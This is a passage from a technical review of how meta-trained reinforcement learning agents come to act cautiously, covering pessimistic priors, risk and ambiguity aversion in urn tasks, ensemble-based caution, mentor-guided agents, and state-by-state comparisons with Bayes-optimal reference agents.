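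Another solution is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. With a Beta(2,6) prior, such an agent would draw a θ above 0.5, and so try the unfamiliar option, in the first round of one episode in sixteen. It would try the option at least once in about 72% of 20-round episodes. Those tries lower its expected reward, so training on reward would move it back towards always choosing the safe option.

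### The Golden Handcuffs agent

An agent that explores enough to be sure of becoming optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite this result as a reason to leave exploration to mentors. Their agent is cautious by design, and the mentors supply the experience it would not seek itself.

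The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. A long run of ordinary rewards makes the agent confident that familiar behavior is safe, but it can't rule out that trying something new would bring rewards of −L from then on. It also has little to gain by finding out, because its rewards are already near the top of the range it considers possible. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster lowers the value of an otherwise perfect plan from 1 to −1.

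A mentor, which may be a human operator or a trusted AI policy, chooses the next action if the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000, for stretches that slowly get longer. The agent updates on whatever happens while a mentor is in control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps.

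They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a mentor has. The L required doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event. The agent can become less cautious as precedents accumulate, though. Its own policy can cause the event for the nth time only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L × 2^(−K−C), where K is the length of that program and C is a constant. A larger L therefore requires more precedents, much as Beta(20,60) required more successes than Beta(2,6).

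Because Ebtekar and Cohen specify the prior, nobody has to infer it from the agent's behavior. But someone who saw only the actions the agent chose itself might well conclude that it followed a rule against anything new. One drawback of the design is that the agent is uncomputable. Another is that it is as cautious about good novelties as bad ones, so it may also be unable to achieve results that the mentors can't. Its safety also depends on the mentors never causing the harm it is supposed to avoid.

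### Forced evidence and its trap

An experimenter can test an ordinary trained agent by making its first few choices for it, as the mentors do, showing it the results, and then letting it choose. The override gives no information about θ, so a Bayesian should treat these outcomes exactly as it would treat the results of its own choices.

The right response depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose the experimenter forces three tries at the start of a 20-round episode and all three succeed. The posterior mean is 5/11, still below 0.5, so the agent in the previous section would decline. The Bayes-optimal agent accepts here because another try gives it information it can use in later rounds. Even if it planned to quit at the first failure in the next two tries and to stay with the option after two successes, its expected total gain over the remaining 17 rounds would be 0.086. Once the experimenter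 has computed the correct responses for this setting, they can run the tests of order, strength of evidence and payoffs.

Correct updating would be good evidence that the agent has a cautious prior, at least over the range tested, because a stored habit of playing safe would not produce the right response to histories the agent never meets.

A failure is much harder to interpret, for the same reason. Early in training, while the agent still chooses at random, about one episode in 4,200 opens with five successes from the unfamiliar option. As the agent learns to play safe, such openings become very rare in its training data, and later weight updates can erase whatever it had learned about them. An agent that ignores five forced successes may never have had enough training on how to respond to them. Comparisons with a reference agent can fail to reveal this problem if the trained agent generates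 the histories, as it did in the bandit comparisons by Mikulik and colleagues.

The problem also occurs in episodes where playing safe is not optimal. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained agents on bandits with one fixed arm that gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best. Exploring the other arms was worthwhile, but RL², a standard method that trains a single network for total reward, earned only 56 on average, while Thompson sampling earned 123.

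Norman and Clune trace this failure to the start of training. A new agent can't yet reliably use what it discovers, so it doesn't consistently return to a good arm after finding one. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and training discourages it. Once the agent stops exploring, it never gets the experience it needs to learn to use discoveries. For two of their three sets of tasks, they also made versions that did not require giving up immediate reward, and standard methods did much better on those. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already described a similar "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

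An agent with this history looks pessimistic about unfamiliar arms, even though the task distribution gives no grounds for pessimism. Its caution reflects how badly it used information early in training. So if the trained agent doesn't explore where a reference agent would, that doesn't show that the trained agent has a more pessimistic prior.

A failed test supports the claim that meta-training produces heuristics rather than priors only if the agent had the chance to learn the posterior. The cause of the failure may not matter much to someone who just wants to know whether a deployed agent will respond to good news, since the agent fails either way.

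### Covering the missing histories

The simplest way to provide that chance is to add random choices during training, but if they are rare, the agent sees few of the possible sequences of outcomes. Suppose an agent plays safe except for random tries in 5% of rounds. It will make five tries, all successful, in only about one 20-round episode in 59,000. By the fifth success the episode is usually nearly over, so the agent has little time to use what it has learned. Rewarding the agent for visiting new states doesn't always solve the problem either. Norman and Clune tested HyperX, a method that starts with such a bonus and gradually removes it. It did badly on both tasks where they tried it, and they argue that the ordinary reward can keep discouraging exploration despite the bonus.

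Forced openings are far more efficient. When the experimenter makes the agent take the unfamiliar option for the first five rounds of a training episode, all five tries succeed in one episode out of 132. Staying with the unfamiliar option for the remaining 15 rounds then earns at least 0.58 more than playing safe, so the agent has an incentive to respond to the evidence.

During training, these outcomes have to be sampled from the task's own θ. If the experimenter inserts successes regardless of θ, the agent should learn that forced successes carry no information about θ, and it will then fail the test because it correctly ignores them. Choosing mostly tasks with a high θ is also a problem, because it changes the task distribution and makes the ideal agent less cautious. After training, the experimenter can choose the test outcomes freely.

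Demonstrations supply whole histories from another source. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a network on the records that a conventional learning algorithm produces as it improves. These records can include discoveries that the network would never have made itself. But the network also learns to copy the actions in them, so it may adopt the algorithm's way of responding to evidence, which need not be Bayesian. Norman and Clune avoid copying an outside teacher by training two policies, one that explores and one that learns to maximize reward from the histories the first produces. Combining the two after training raised the average reward on their bandits to 128.

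The experimenter can also show the agent the payoff the unfamiliar option would have given, as in the previous section. Every training history then contains evidence about θ, whatever the agent chooses. If the network is also trained to forecast those payoffs with log loss, training directly favors learning the posterior, even in episodes where the safe option is always best.

All of these methods change the agent under study, so seeing an agent learn to update after forced openings is little evidence about whether the original agent had a prior. A better test is to train two copies of the same network, one with forced openings and one without, and give both the same forced evidence. If only the first copy updates, the network can learn the posterior, and the second copy did not because its training lacked those histories. If neither updates, the experimenter should next check whether the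 network's memory is too small or its training too short.

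## Urn-choosing agents trained to avoid risk and ambiguity

In the cases so far, an agent with a cautious prior turned down the unfamiliar option because it expected less reward from it. An agent can also turn down an option it expects to bring more reward, because it is averse to uncertainty itself. Its beliefs may be accurate and its caution may still respond to evidence, so neither a pessimistic prior nor a simple stored rule explains its choices. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents of this kind and tested them on choices between urns of colored marbles.

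Decision theorists distinguish *risk*, where an agent knows the odds, from *ambiguity*, where it doesn't. Rolling a fair die or drawing from an urn with visible contents involves risk, while drawing from an urn that someone filled out of sight involves ambiguity. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, according to The Decoder's news article about the experiments, *Deepmind shows how AI can deal with uncertainty*.

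Each attitude to uncertainty has its own formula for valuing an option. Let R be the reward from one draw. A Bayes-optimal agent uses the expected reward, E[R]. A risk-sensitive agent adds λ times the variance of R, and is risk-averse if λ is negative. An ambiguity-averse agent calculates E[R] under each prior in a set and uses the lowest value. The table applies the formulas to two urns of ten marbles, where drawing a winning marble gives a reward of 1 and drawing any other marble gives 0.

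| Agent | Value of an option | Six winning marbles | Four to eight winning marbles, best estimate six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | E[R] | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risk-averse | E[R] + λ Var[R], with λ = −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ambiguity-averse | lowest E[R] over the set of priors | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the alternative is a sure payment of 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent draws from either urn, while the risk-averse agent always takes the payment. The ambiguity-averse agent draws only from the urn whose contents it knows.

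An agent can also have both a pessimistic prior and an aversion to bad outcomes. Shen (2024) includes both in a model of mice exploring an unfamiliar object, and finds that the time a mouse spends at the object doesn't fully capture how timid it is.

### Tilting the odds during training

Ordinary meta-training produces the Bayes-optimal agent. To produce a risk-sensitive one, Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the experiences that the agent learns from. Normally, the training program draws each outcome x with its true probability p(x). In the modified version, it reads off the agent's own estimate V(x) of the reward to expect if x happens, and draws x with a probability proportional to

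p(x) × exp(βV(x)).

A negative β makes disappointing outcomes more common, and a positive β does the same for welcome ones. The agent learns from these skewed outcomes in the usual way, and its new estimates determine how the next outcomes are skewed.

With six winning marbles in the urn and β = −0.5, the weights are 0.6 × e^(−0.5) = 0.364 for a win and 0.4 for a loss, so wins make up 48% of the training draws instead of 60%. An agent that maximizes its average reward in this training will therefore prefer a guaranteed 0.5 to a draw from the urn. When β is small, the tilted average is approximately E[R] + β Var[R], which is the risk-sensitive formula with λ = β.

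In the urn experiments, each urn held ten marbles divided among three colors, which gives 66 possible compositions. Grau-Moya and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. Agents trained with a negative β favored the less variable urn, even when its expected reward was somewhat lower, while agents trained with a positive β favored the more variable one.

The risk-averse agent is Bayes-optimal for the unlucky world it trained in, so it arguably has a pessimistic prior, but one about its luck rather than the contents of the urn. If green marbles start to lose and the others start to win, an agent that believes green marbles are rare should become more optimistic. The risk-averse agent should stay pessimistic, because the tilt in training always worked against whichever marbles were winning at the time.

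### Exchanging the payoffs

Ellsberg's example uses one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the color of a ball pays $100. In a passage that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes, Einhorn and Hogarth report that most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in both. Yet many people prefer to bet on the urn with known contents.

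Grau-Moya and colleagues use Ellsberg's argument to show that a single pessimistic prior can't explain this preference. If red pays, an agent might avoid the unknown urn because it thinks only 40% of the balls in it are red. But if the two colors' values are exchanged so that black pays, the same belief implies a 60% chance of drawing black, so the agent should switch to the unknown urn. An ambiguity-averse agent whose priors put the share of red anywhere from 40% to 60% has a worst case of 40% for either color, so it should keep avoiding the unknown urn.

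An agent that assigns each color a probability of exactly one half is indifferent, and might choose the known urn both times because of how it breaks ties. The experimenter can rule this out by adding a bonus of 0.01 to any bet on the unknown urn. If a correct bet earns a reward of 1, the values of the two bets on the unknown urn add up to 1.02 under any single prior, so at least one is worth 0.51 or more. An agent with a single prior that maximizes expected reward can't turn down both.

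Risk aversion can't explain two refusals either, if each choice is about a single draw. If red and black are equally likely, one draw from the unknown urn has the same mean and variance as one from the known urn. But the variances differ when an agent has to commit to one urn for many draws. Suppose each urn contains ten marbles and the agent draws 20 times with replacement. If the known urn is half red, the total number of red marbles drawn from it has a variance of 5. For an unknown urn in which every number of red marbles from zero to ten is equally likely, the variance is 43. A risk-averse agent with a single, balanced prior would then avoid the unknown urn both before and after the swap.

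The swap also exposes a difference that the earlier tests miss. The earlier agent with a Beta(2,6) prior compares an unfamiliar option with a safe payoff of 0.5 and sees every outcome whether or not it takes the option. An ambiguity-averse agent in the same setting holds two priors, Beta(2,6) and its mirror image Beta(6,2), and updates both by Bayes' rule. As long as successes pay, the lower posterior mean, which this agent uses, always comes from Beta(2,6). The two agents therefore make the same choice after every possible history, and reordering or forcing the evidence cannot distinguish them. If failures pay instead, then before any evidence the first agent values the option at 0.75 and accepts it, while the second values it at 0.25 and declines.

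Ambiguity aversion fades as evidence comes in, even when the evidence favors neither side. The agent with two priors values the option at 0.43 after ten successes and ten failures, and at 0.48 after fifty of each, whichever outcome pays. A neutral Bayesian with a Beta(4,4) prior stays at 0.5 throughout. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar pattern for agents averse to uncertainty about their model of the world. On average, such an agent underestimates the true value by an amount that grows with its aversion and shrinks with more data.

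The experimenter must fix the contents of the urn before announcing which color pays. Otherwise an ordinary Bayesian might reasonably suspect that someone has stacked the urn against whichever color it needs, and decline both times. A more serious limitation is that an agent with a cached rule, such as "avoid any urn with hidden contents", also declines both times. Swapping the color that pays can rule out a single prior over the contents, but other tests are needed to separate ambiguity aversion from a heuristic.

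People's choices seem to reflect more than one prior. In laboratory data that *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyzes, models with multiple priors explain choices under ambiguity better than models restricted to a uniform prior. Some of that advantage is automatic, because allowing a model more priors can't worsen its measured fit.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with unknown odds. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. In two of the models, steering towards sadness weakened this preference. Such steering gives a model no information about the urns' contents, so the change is hard to explain as an update of beliefs.

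### An ensemble that disagrees about the unfamiliar

To avoid ambiguity, an agent needs a signal that it lacks knowledge. A forecast of 0.5 isn't enough, since it could be based on a thousand draws or on none. Grau-Moya and colleagues got this signal from an ensemble of 20 agents. Because of the coverage problem described in the first section, the agents tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones.

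The experimenters first train the ensemble, then train a further agent, the *top policy*, which receives the outputs of all 20 members and makes the choice. The Decoder compares the outputs to conflicting advice. The top policy learns to avoid situations in which the members disagree if those tend to go badly, and to seek them out if they tend to go well. Its reward contains no formula for ambiguity aversion.

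*SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which describes a control system for laboratory robots, also uses disagreement in an ensemble to detect unfamiliar states. It presents the link between disagreement and error as a hypothesis, and the link can fail. Twenty networks with the same architecture and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and because they agree, the top policy would get no signal to act cautiously.

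In the sequential version of the urn task, an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent can learn about an urn by drawing from it. Each draw turns some of the ambiguity into risk, so if the agent prefers the certain urn in order to avoid ambiguity, that preference should weaken as it learns. A rule that responds only to the label "unknown urn" would leave the preference unchanged.

To test more directly what the agents had learned, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave them either good or bad experiences with blue marbles, which stood for something unfamiliar, and then introduced yellow ones. Agents with bad experiences of blue marbles preferred the certain urn to one with yellow marbles, while agents with good experiences were drawn to the yellow marbles. The agents seem to have learned something about unfamiliar marbles in general, since a rule about blue marbles wouldn't apply to yellow ones.

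This result also blurs the contrast with a cautious prior. The top policy learned from rewards, like any other meta-trained agent, so its aversion can be described as an expectation that unfamiliar things yield low rewards. Swapping the values of red and green wouldn't reverse that expectation, because it concerns novelty itself. Declining the unknown urn both times therefore rules out a single prior over its contents, but the agent may either dislike ambiguity or have learned to expect losses from it. An experimenter could look for the difference by making yellow marbles yield high rewards for a while and measuring how fast the caution fades and whether the agent is also less cautious about the next new color.

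### How the top policy can bypass the ensemble

Grau-Moya and colleagues warn against letting the top policy see the raw state (the marbles themselves) as well as the ensemble's outputs, because it can then bypass the ensemble. Suppose every unfamiliar marble in training was blue and blue marbles usually lost. "Avoid blue" would then earn as much reward as "avoid what the ensemble disagrees about", and the agent may well learn the color rule first because it can read the color from a single input. It would then have a cached cautious heuristic, even though its designers built it to respond to uncertainty, and nobody would notice until an unfamiliar yellow marble appeared.

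Hiding the raw state makes the shortcut harder to learn, but may not remove it. The 20 outputs together could form a recognizable pattern for blue marbles, which the top policy could memorize without measuring disagreement. A good test therefore needs several new colors on which the ensemble disagrees in different ways. The two-stage design also makes it easy for the experimenter to replace the 20 outputs for a yellow marble with 20 identical ones, or to make the outputs disagree for a familiar urn. If disagreement causes the caution, the agent should stop being cautious about the yellow marble and become cautious about the familiar urn.

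Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried the method in a grid world where an agent moves around collecting marbles, with 20 marbles and 80 steps. Green marbles were good, red ones were bad, and gray ones were unknown. The Decoder reports that, across 200 layouts, the ambiguity-seeking agent collected significantly more gray marbles than its competitor, more red ones as a result, and significantly more green ones overall. The experiment shows that a trained attitude to ambiguity can affect a sequence of movements. It doesn't identify the mechanism, because an agent with an optimistic prior about gray marbles would also collect more of them. And since the ambiguity-seeking agent collected more marbles of every color, part of the difference in gray marbles may come from how many each agent collected overall.

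### Computing caution from explicit uncertainty

The bypass problem arises because a network has to learn what to do about uncertainty. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) instead puts the aversion in a separate algorithm, which computes a policy from explicit uncertainty about rewards. Its main example uses images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which no digit is correct, and it is not told that asking for help is safe.

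The reward predictions come from 2,000 networks, each trained from different initial weights and with the examples in a different order. The networks consistently predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, but their predictions often differ on which digit is the right label for a boot. The algorithm repeatedly samples N of the networks and improves the policy according to the k networks that predict the lowest rewards for it. This maximizes the average prediction when k = N, and the lowest of 20 predictions when k = 1 and N = 20.

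In a simplified case, suppose each network predicts a reward of either 0 or 1 for calling the boot a five, and no other digit looks promising. Averaging favors "five" over asking for help if more than 25% of the networks predict 1. Under the 1-of-20 rule, "five" has a positive value only when all twenty sampled networks predict 1, so more than 93% of the networks must predict 1 for "five" to beat asking for help.

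A conventional agent that followed a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. When the 1-of-20 agent computed a separate policy for each image, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. The letters it didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", resembled digits. When it computed one policy for the whole set of clothing images, it asked for help on only 29% of them, because the worst networks for the set needn't be the worst for any particular image. So an agent's measured caution can change threefold even when its beliefs and aversion stay the same.

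Another task tests whether agents follow a simple rule, such as "ask for help when the image looks strange". Help is available only when an extra input indicates it, and asking at any other time brings the worst payoff. The cautious agents asked for help on strange images when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked, and instead chose digits with a small reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for a mistake.

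Varying the amount of training data gives further evidence that the caution comes from the beliefs. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digits, even the most averse setting did not produce caution, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help reliably earns a reward of 0.25. With 10%, greater aversion again meant more caution, and the link was stronger than with the full dataset. The experimenter can change the beliefs through the data and the aversion through k and N. After training, a meta-trained agent has no separate settings for the two, since both are somewhere in its weights.

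The approach also worked in a small driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, so the training data didn't include the penalty for hitting one on the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, agents that maximized the average prediction drove at nearly full speed. The more averse agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks had generalized the penalty from the roadside to the road.

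In the journal version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2025) define caution as an aversion to the uncertainty that remains after training, and they deliberately study the agent's first response to novelty. The agent doesn't adapt after that response, so ten harmless outcomes would not change its caution, even though the caution came from something like a posterior. Changing it would require retraining the networks on the new outcomes. An experimenter who tested only for updating during deployment would therefore mistake this agent for one with a cached heuristic.

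### Risk-sensitive training since 2022

Several newer methods also keep the uncertainty explicit. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the approach of Mohammedalamen and colleagues to settings where the agent may never observe some of its rewards. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates risk aversion from ambiguity aversion in a driving task. A short route through three hazardous cells is better on average than a long detour, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. The paper compares two agents that are equally averse to bad outcomes. One uses a single best estimate of each cell's crash probability, and the other uses every estimate reasonably compatible with the data.

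The agent with single estimates is unsafe while it has few observations of the hazards. If the data contain two drives through a cell and no crash, it estimates the danger there as zero, and no amount of risk aversion will make it avoid the cell. The agent with a range of estimates takes the detour however much data it has. With enough observations, both agents reject the short route, so an experimenter who tested them only with plentiful data would find no difference.

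An agent can recognize that a state is unfamiliar without becoming cautious. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a newly discovered state the average value of the states the agent already knows, so the agent treats the new state as ordinary until it learns otherwise.

Eldeeb and Alves (2025) also build caution into meta-learning in *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making*. They train drones for communication networks with a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns and with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the training data. This penalty discourages unfamiliar actions without requiring a posterior over their outcomes. The drones adapt to a new task by updating their weights, so the experimenter has to test their response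 to evidence after the update.

*Fast and Robust* (2025) trains a meta-learning agent on hard tasks more often, to improve its returns on the hardest ones. On simulated robots, the method raised the average return over the worst tenth of tasks by more than 15% compared with its rivals on all but one benchmark, while average performance stayed about the same as with ordinary training. Unlike tilting outcomes or adding a top policy, choosing hard tasks more often changes the task distribution and therefore the prior. If training reaches the optimum, the result is an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent with a more pessimistic prior. Although the method is meant to make agents robust to the worst case, such an agent should behave like any other agent with a single prior in a payoff-swap test.

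## Bandit-playing networks compared state by state with Bayes-optimal agents

In the urn experiments, agents with quite different internals could decline the same urn, so their choices alone couldn't show why they were cautious. Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the agent, testing whether a trained network's internal states could stand in for those of a Bayes-optimal reference agent, and vice versa. To test the theory that meta-training leads to Bayesian updating, they chose tasks simple enough to have a known optimal solution.

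In ten of the fourteen tasks, the network forecasts coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from a normal or exponential distribution. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent sees only the reward from the arm it chooses. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and each task has its own prior.

None of the tasks has a safe option, but two have lopsided priors that make them relevant to caution. One is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn from Beta(1,5), so heads come up one time in six on average. The other is a bandit with a promising arm that has a Beta(2,1) prior (mean 2/3) and an unpromising arm that has a Beta(1,2) prior (mean 1/3).

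For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks from different random starting weights. They trained the forecasting networks to minimize log loss, with a memory of 64 numbers, and the bandit players to maximize discounted reward, with a memory of 512 numbers.

### How the reference agent plays a bandit

The ideal forecaster follows a short formula, but playing a bandit optimally is harder because the agent also has to weigh what it would learn from each pull. Mikulik and colleagues handled this with the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An arm's index is the sure payoff per round that the agent would find exactly as good as the arm. The agent pulls the arm with the highest index.

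Suppose two rounds remain and an arm pays 1 with an unknown chance, for which the prior is uniform. Call the sure payoff λ. The first pull gains 1/2 − λ on average. Half the time it succeeds, which raises the arm's mean to 2/3, and the agent pulls again. Otherwise the mean drops to 1/3 and the agent takes the sure payoff. It is indifferent at the start when

(1/2 − λ) + 1/2 × (2/3 − λ) = 0,

so the index is 5/9, or about 0.56. The arm's mean is only 0.5, and the difference is the value of what the first pull reveals.

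In *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, Edwards (2019) calculates the Gittins index for longer tasks by working backwards from a distant final round and repeatedly halving the range in which λ can lie. In an endless task with the discount factor of 0.95 per step that Mikulik and colleagues used in training, the uniform arm has an index of about 0.76.

The index saves much computation because each arm's index depends only on that arm. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes this as splitting the optimal solution into independent parts. In 20 rounds, one arm can reach 231 combinations of successes and failures, while ten arms together can reach about 1.4 × 10^11.

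But the theorem behind the rule requires an endless task and a constant discount factor, as *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out, and these episodes stop after 20 steps. An agent using indices for an endless task would explore too much near the end. On the last step it would pull an untried arm with an index of 0.76 rather than one known to pay 0.7, although it could no longer use what it learned. A network that rightly stopped exploring would look too cautious by comparison. Indices computed for the remaining rounds work much better, and with two arms and short tasks they produce play that is almost indistinguishable from optimal. If the two arms pay either 0 or 1, an experimenter could instead solve the task exactly by computer, because 20 rounds allow only 10,626 belief states.

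### How closely the behavior matched

On the forecasting tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference agent's forecast and the network's at each step, summed it over each episode, and averaged the sums over 500 episodes. For a coin with a uniform prior, the typical untrained network scored 3.18 and the typical trained one 0.006. Across all ten forecasting tasks, the median after training ranged from 0.001 to 0.066.

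The Beta(1,5) coin produced the closest match, at 0.001. So meta-training can give a network a pessimistic prior that responds to evidence at about the right rate, at least on common histories. Rare histories barely affect the average. Only one episode in 252 opens with five heads, so the 500 test episodes would contain about two. The correct forecast after five heads is 6/11, or 0.55. A network that forecast 0.3 at that point would add 0.0005 to its score.

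Bandits needed a different measure, since several policies can be optimal. If both arms have the same prior, either is a good first choice, and it would be unfair to penalize a network for picking the one that the reference agent didn't. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared average rewards. Before training, the networks' rewards differed from the reference agent's by 0.083 to 0.415, depending on the bandit. After training the difference was between 0.002 and 0.010. (These must be rewards per step, because choosing at random in the lopsided bandit costs more than 3 over a whole episode.)

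A reward-based measure can't detect a difference in caution that doesn't affect reward, such as the one between the two agents that always played safe in the earlier 20-round example.

A habit that loses reward can still score well on this measure. In the lopsided bandit, an agent with no memory that always pulls the more promising arm earns 0.667 per step, while an agent that knew both arms' true payoffs would earn 0.7. The Bayes-optimal agent can't earn more than 0.7, so the habit trails it by at most 0.033. An untrained network trails it by 0.151 and trained networks by 0.004, so an agent that learns nothing during the episode can achieve at least four-fifths of the measured improvement.

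### Mapping one agent's states onto the other's

The internal comparison treats both agents as *state machines*, which compute a new state from the old state and each new observation, and produce outputs from their states. The reference agent's state is its sufficient statistic, such as the counts of successes and failures for each arm, and the network's state is its memory. One machine *simulates* another if some fixed map translates the other's states into its own so that the states still correspond after each observation and the outputs match. If each can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

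Trained networks meet this standard only approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how far they fall short. They first gave both agents the same experience. In a forecasting task, both agents simply see the same observations. In a bandit, two agents choosing independently could pull different arms and see different payoffs, so only the trained network plays, and the reference agent updates its counts from the network's pulls.

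The experimenters recorded both agents' states over 500 episodes. They reduced the network's memory to its two to four main directions of variation, matching the number of values in the sufficient statistic. In the trained networks, those directions held 88% to 97% of the variance. They then trained a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's and tested it on 500 new episodes.

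The *state error* is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the real ones. Both sets of states were rescaled to unit variance, so guessing the average state every time would give an error of about 1. To find the *output error*, the experimenters put the translated state into the other agent and compared the resulting output with the original agent's. When translating from network to reference, the reference agent acts on counts read from the network's memory, and when translating the other way, the network acts on a memory state constructed from the reference agent's counts.

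The table gives the median errors before and after training for five of the fourteen tasks.

| Task | State error, network to reference | Output error, network to reference | State error, reference to network | Output error, reference to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1,1) | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(1,5) | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
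| Bandit, both arms Beta(1,1) | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Bandit, Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
| Bandit, bell-curve payoffs with variance 1 | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

The output errors for the coins appear to be averages per forecast, so they aren't directly comparable with the summed divergences above.

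The networks match the Bayes-optimal reference very well. After training, their output error was 0.013 or less in every forecasting task except one with an exponential distribution. Mikulik and colleagues mention numerical problems in estimating the divergence for tasks of that kind.

The match is much weaker when mapping from the reference agent to the network. On the Beta(1,5) coin, where behavior matched best, training reduced the output error by only about half. In the bandits, training raised the error in three tasks and hardly changed it in the fourth. The title *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* therefore fits the forecasters better than the bandit players.

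### Histories that the network keeps apart

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For a coin with a uniform prior, the reference agent counts two heads and one tail after either heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, and gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next flip. A network may make the same forecast after both sequences but end up in different memory states. Translating from the network to the reference agent is then easy, because both memory states can map to the same counts. No function can do the reverse, because it would have to map one pair of counts to two memory states. A translator trained to minimize squared error in that direction will output a state between the two, possibly one the network never enters on its own.

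Such a network has a sufficient statistic, but not a minimal one. Training doesn't reward it for merging states that lead to the same forecasts. After 20 tosses there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible pairs of counts, so the network could store a lot of redundant detail.

The errors in the table suggest that the procedure may be partly to blame. For the Beta(1,5) coin, the reference-to-network state error is only 0.010, so the counts predict the network's two main directions of memory almost perfectly. The error would be larger if the network stored the order of the tosses along those directions. The problem probably comes from the other 62 directions, which the experimenters set to their average values when they constructed a memory state. Those directions hold little variance, but the network's output may depend on them. For instance, if the network's natural states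 form a curved surface, flattening it to two dimensions would produce unnatural states even for a network that had merged every equivalent history.

One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues suggested that the extra detail could instead reflect spurious correlations the network had learned from its training data, in which case the match in behavior might break down on new kinds of tasks. The reviewer wanted to see rival hypotheses and tests designed to rule them out. The published paper includes episodes of 30 steps, longer than any in training. The networks performed well on them, but the tasks still came from the training distribution.

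To test whether the network uses the order of tosses it has stored, an experimenter could give one copy heads-tails-heads and another tails-heads-heads, then give both the same long series of tosses. If their forecasts never differ, the network stores the order without using it. For a cautious agent, one history could be an early injury followed by harmless outcomes, and the other could be the same outcomes with the injury at the end.

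### The reservoir effect

In the bandits, the state error from network to reference was already low before training, at 0.028 to 0.119, even though an untrained network has random weights and makes useless choices. Training reduced the error only slightly in three bandits and increased it in the lopsided one.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*. A large recurrent network with random weights still changes its memory with every observation, and different histories very likely leave it in different states, so its memory is in effect a complete record of the episode. A translator can then learn to count the successes and failures in that record, and so does the counting that the network seemed to be doing.

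In the bandit with two uniform arms, untrained networks differed from the reference agent by 0.109 in reward. The difference was 0.114 when the reference agent worked from counts read from the untrained memory. The memory therefore contained nearly everything needed to play well, but the networks did not use it.

If the experimenters had measured only the trained networks' state error, they could have mistaken this record for a belief state. The untrained baseline shows how much of a low state error comes from memory alone. Output error checks whether the network's behavior agrees with the decoded beliefs, and the reference-to-network comparison can reveal detail that the beliefs don't require. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* applied the method to harder tasks and kept the two-way comparison.

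Another reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the match was due to the translator, which has three hidden layers, rather than the agent. The reviewer proposed adding an agent that sees only the last few observations, which would be a useful control for cached heuristics such as counting streaks. Mikulik and colleagues did train networks with such limited windows. Short windows badly reduced performance, and the benefit of a longer window depended strongly on the task. But they reported only these networks' performance, without comparing their internal states with the reference agent's.

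### Applying the method to a cautious agent

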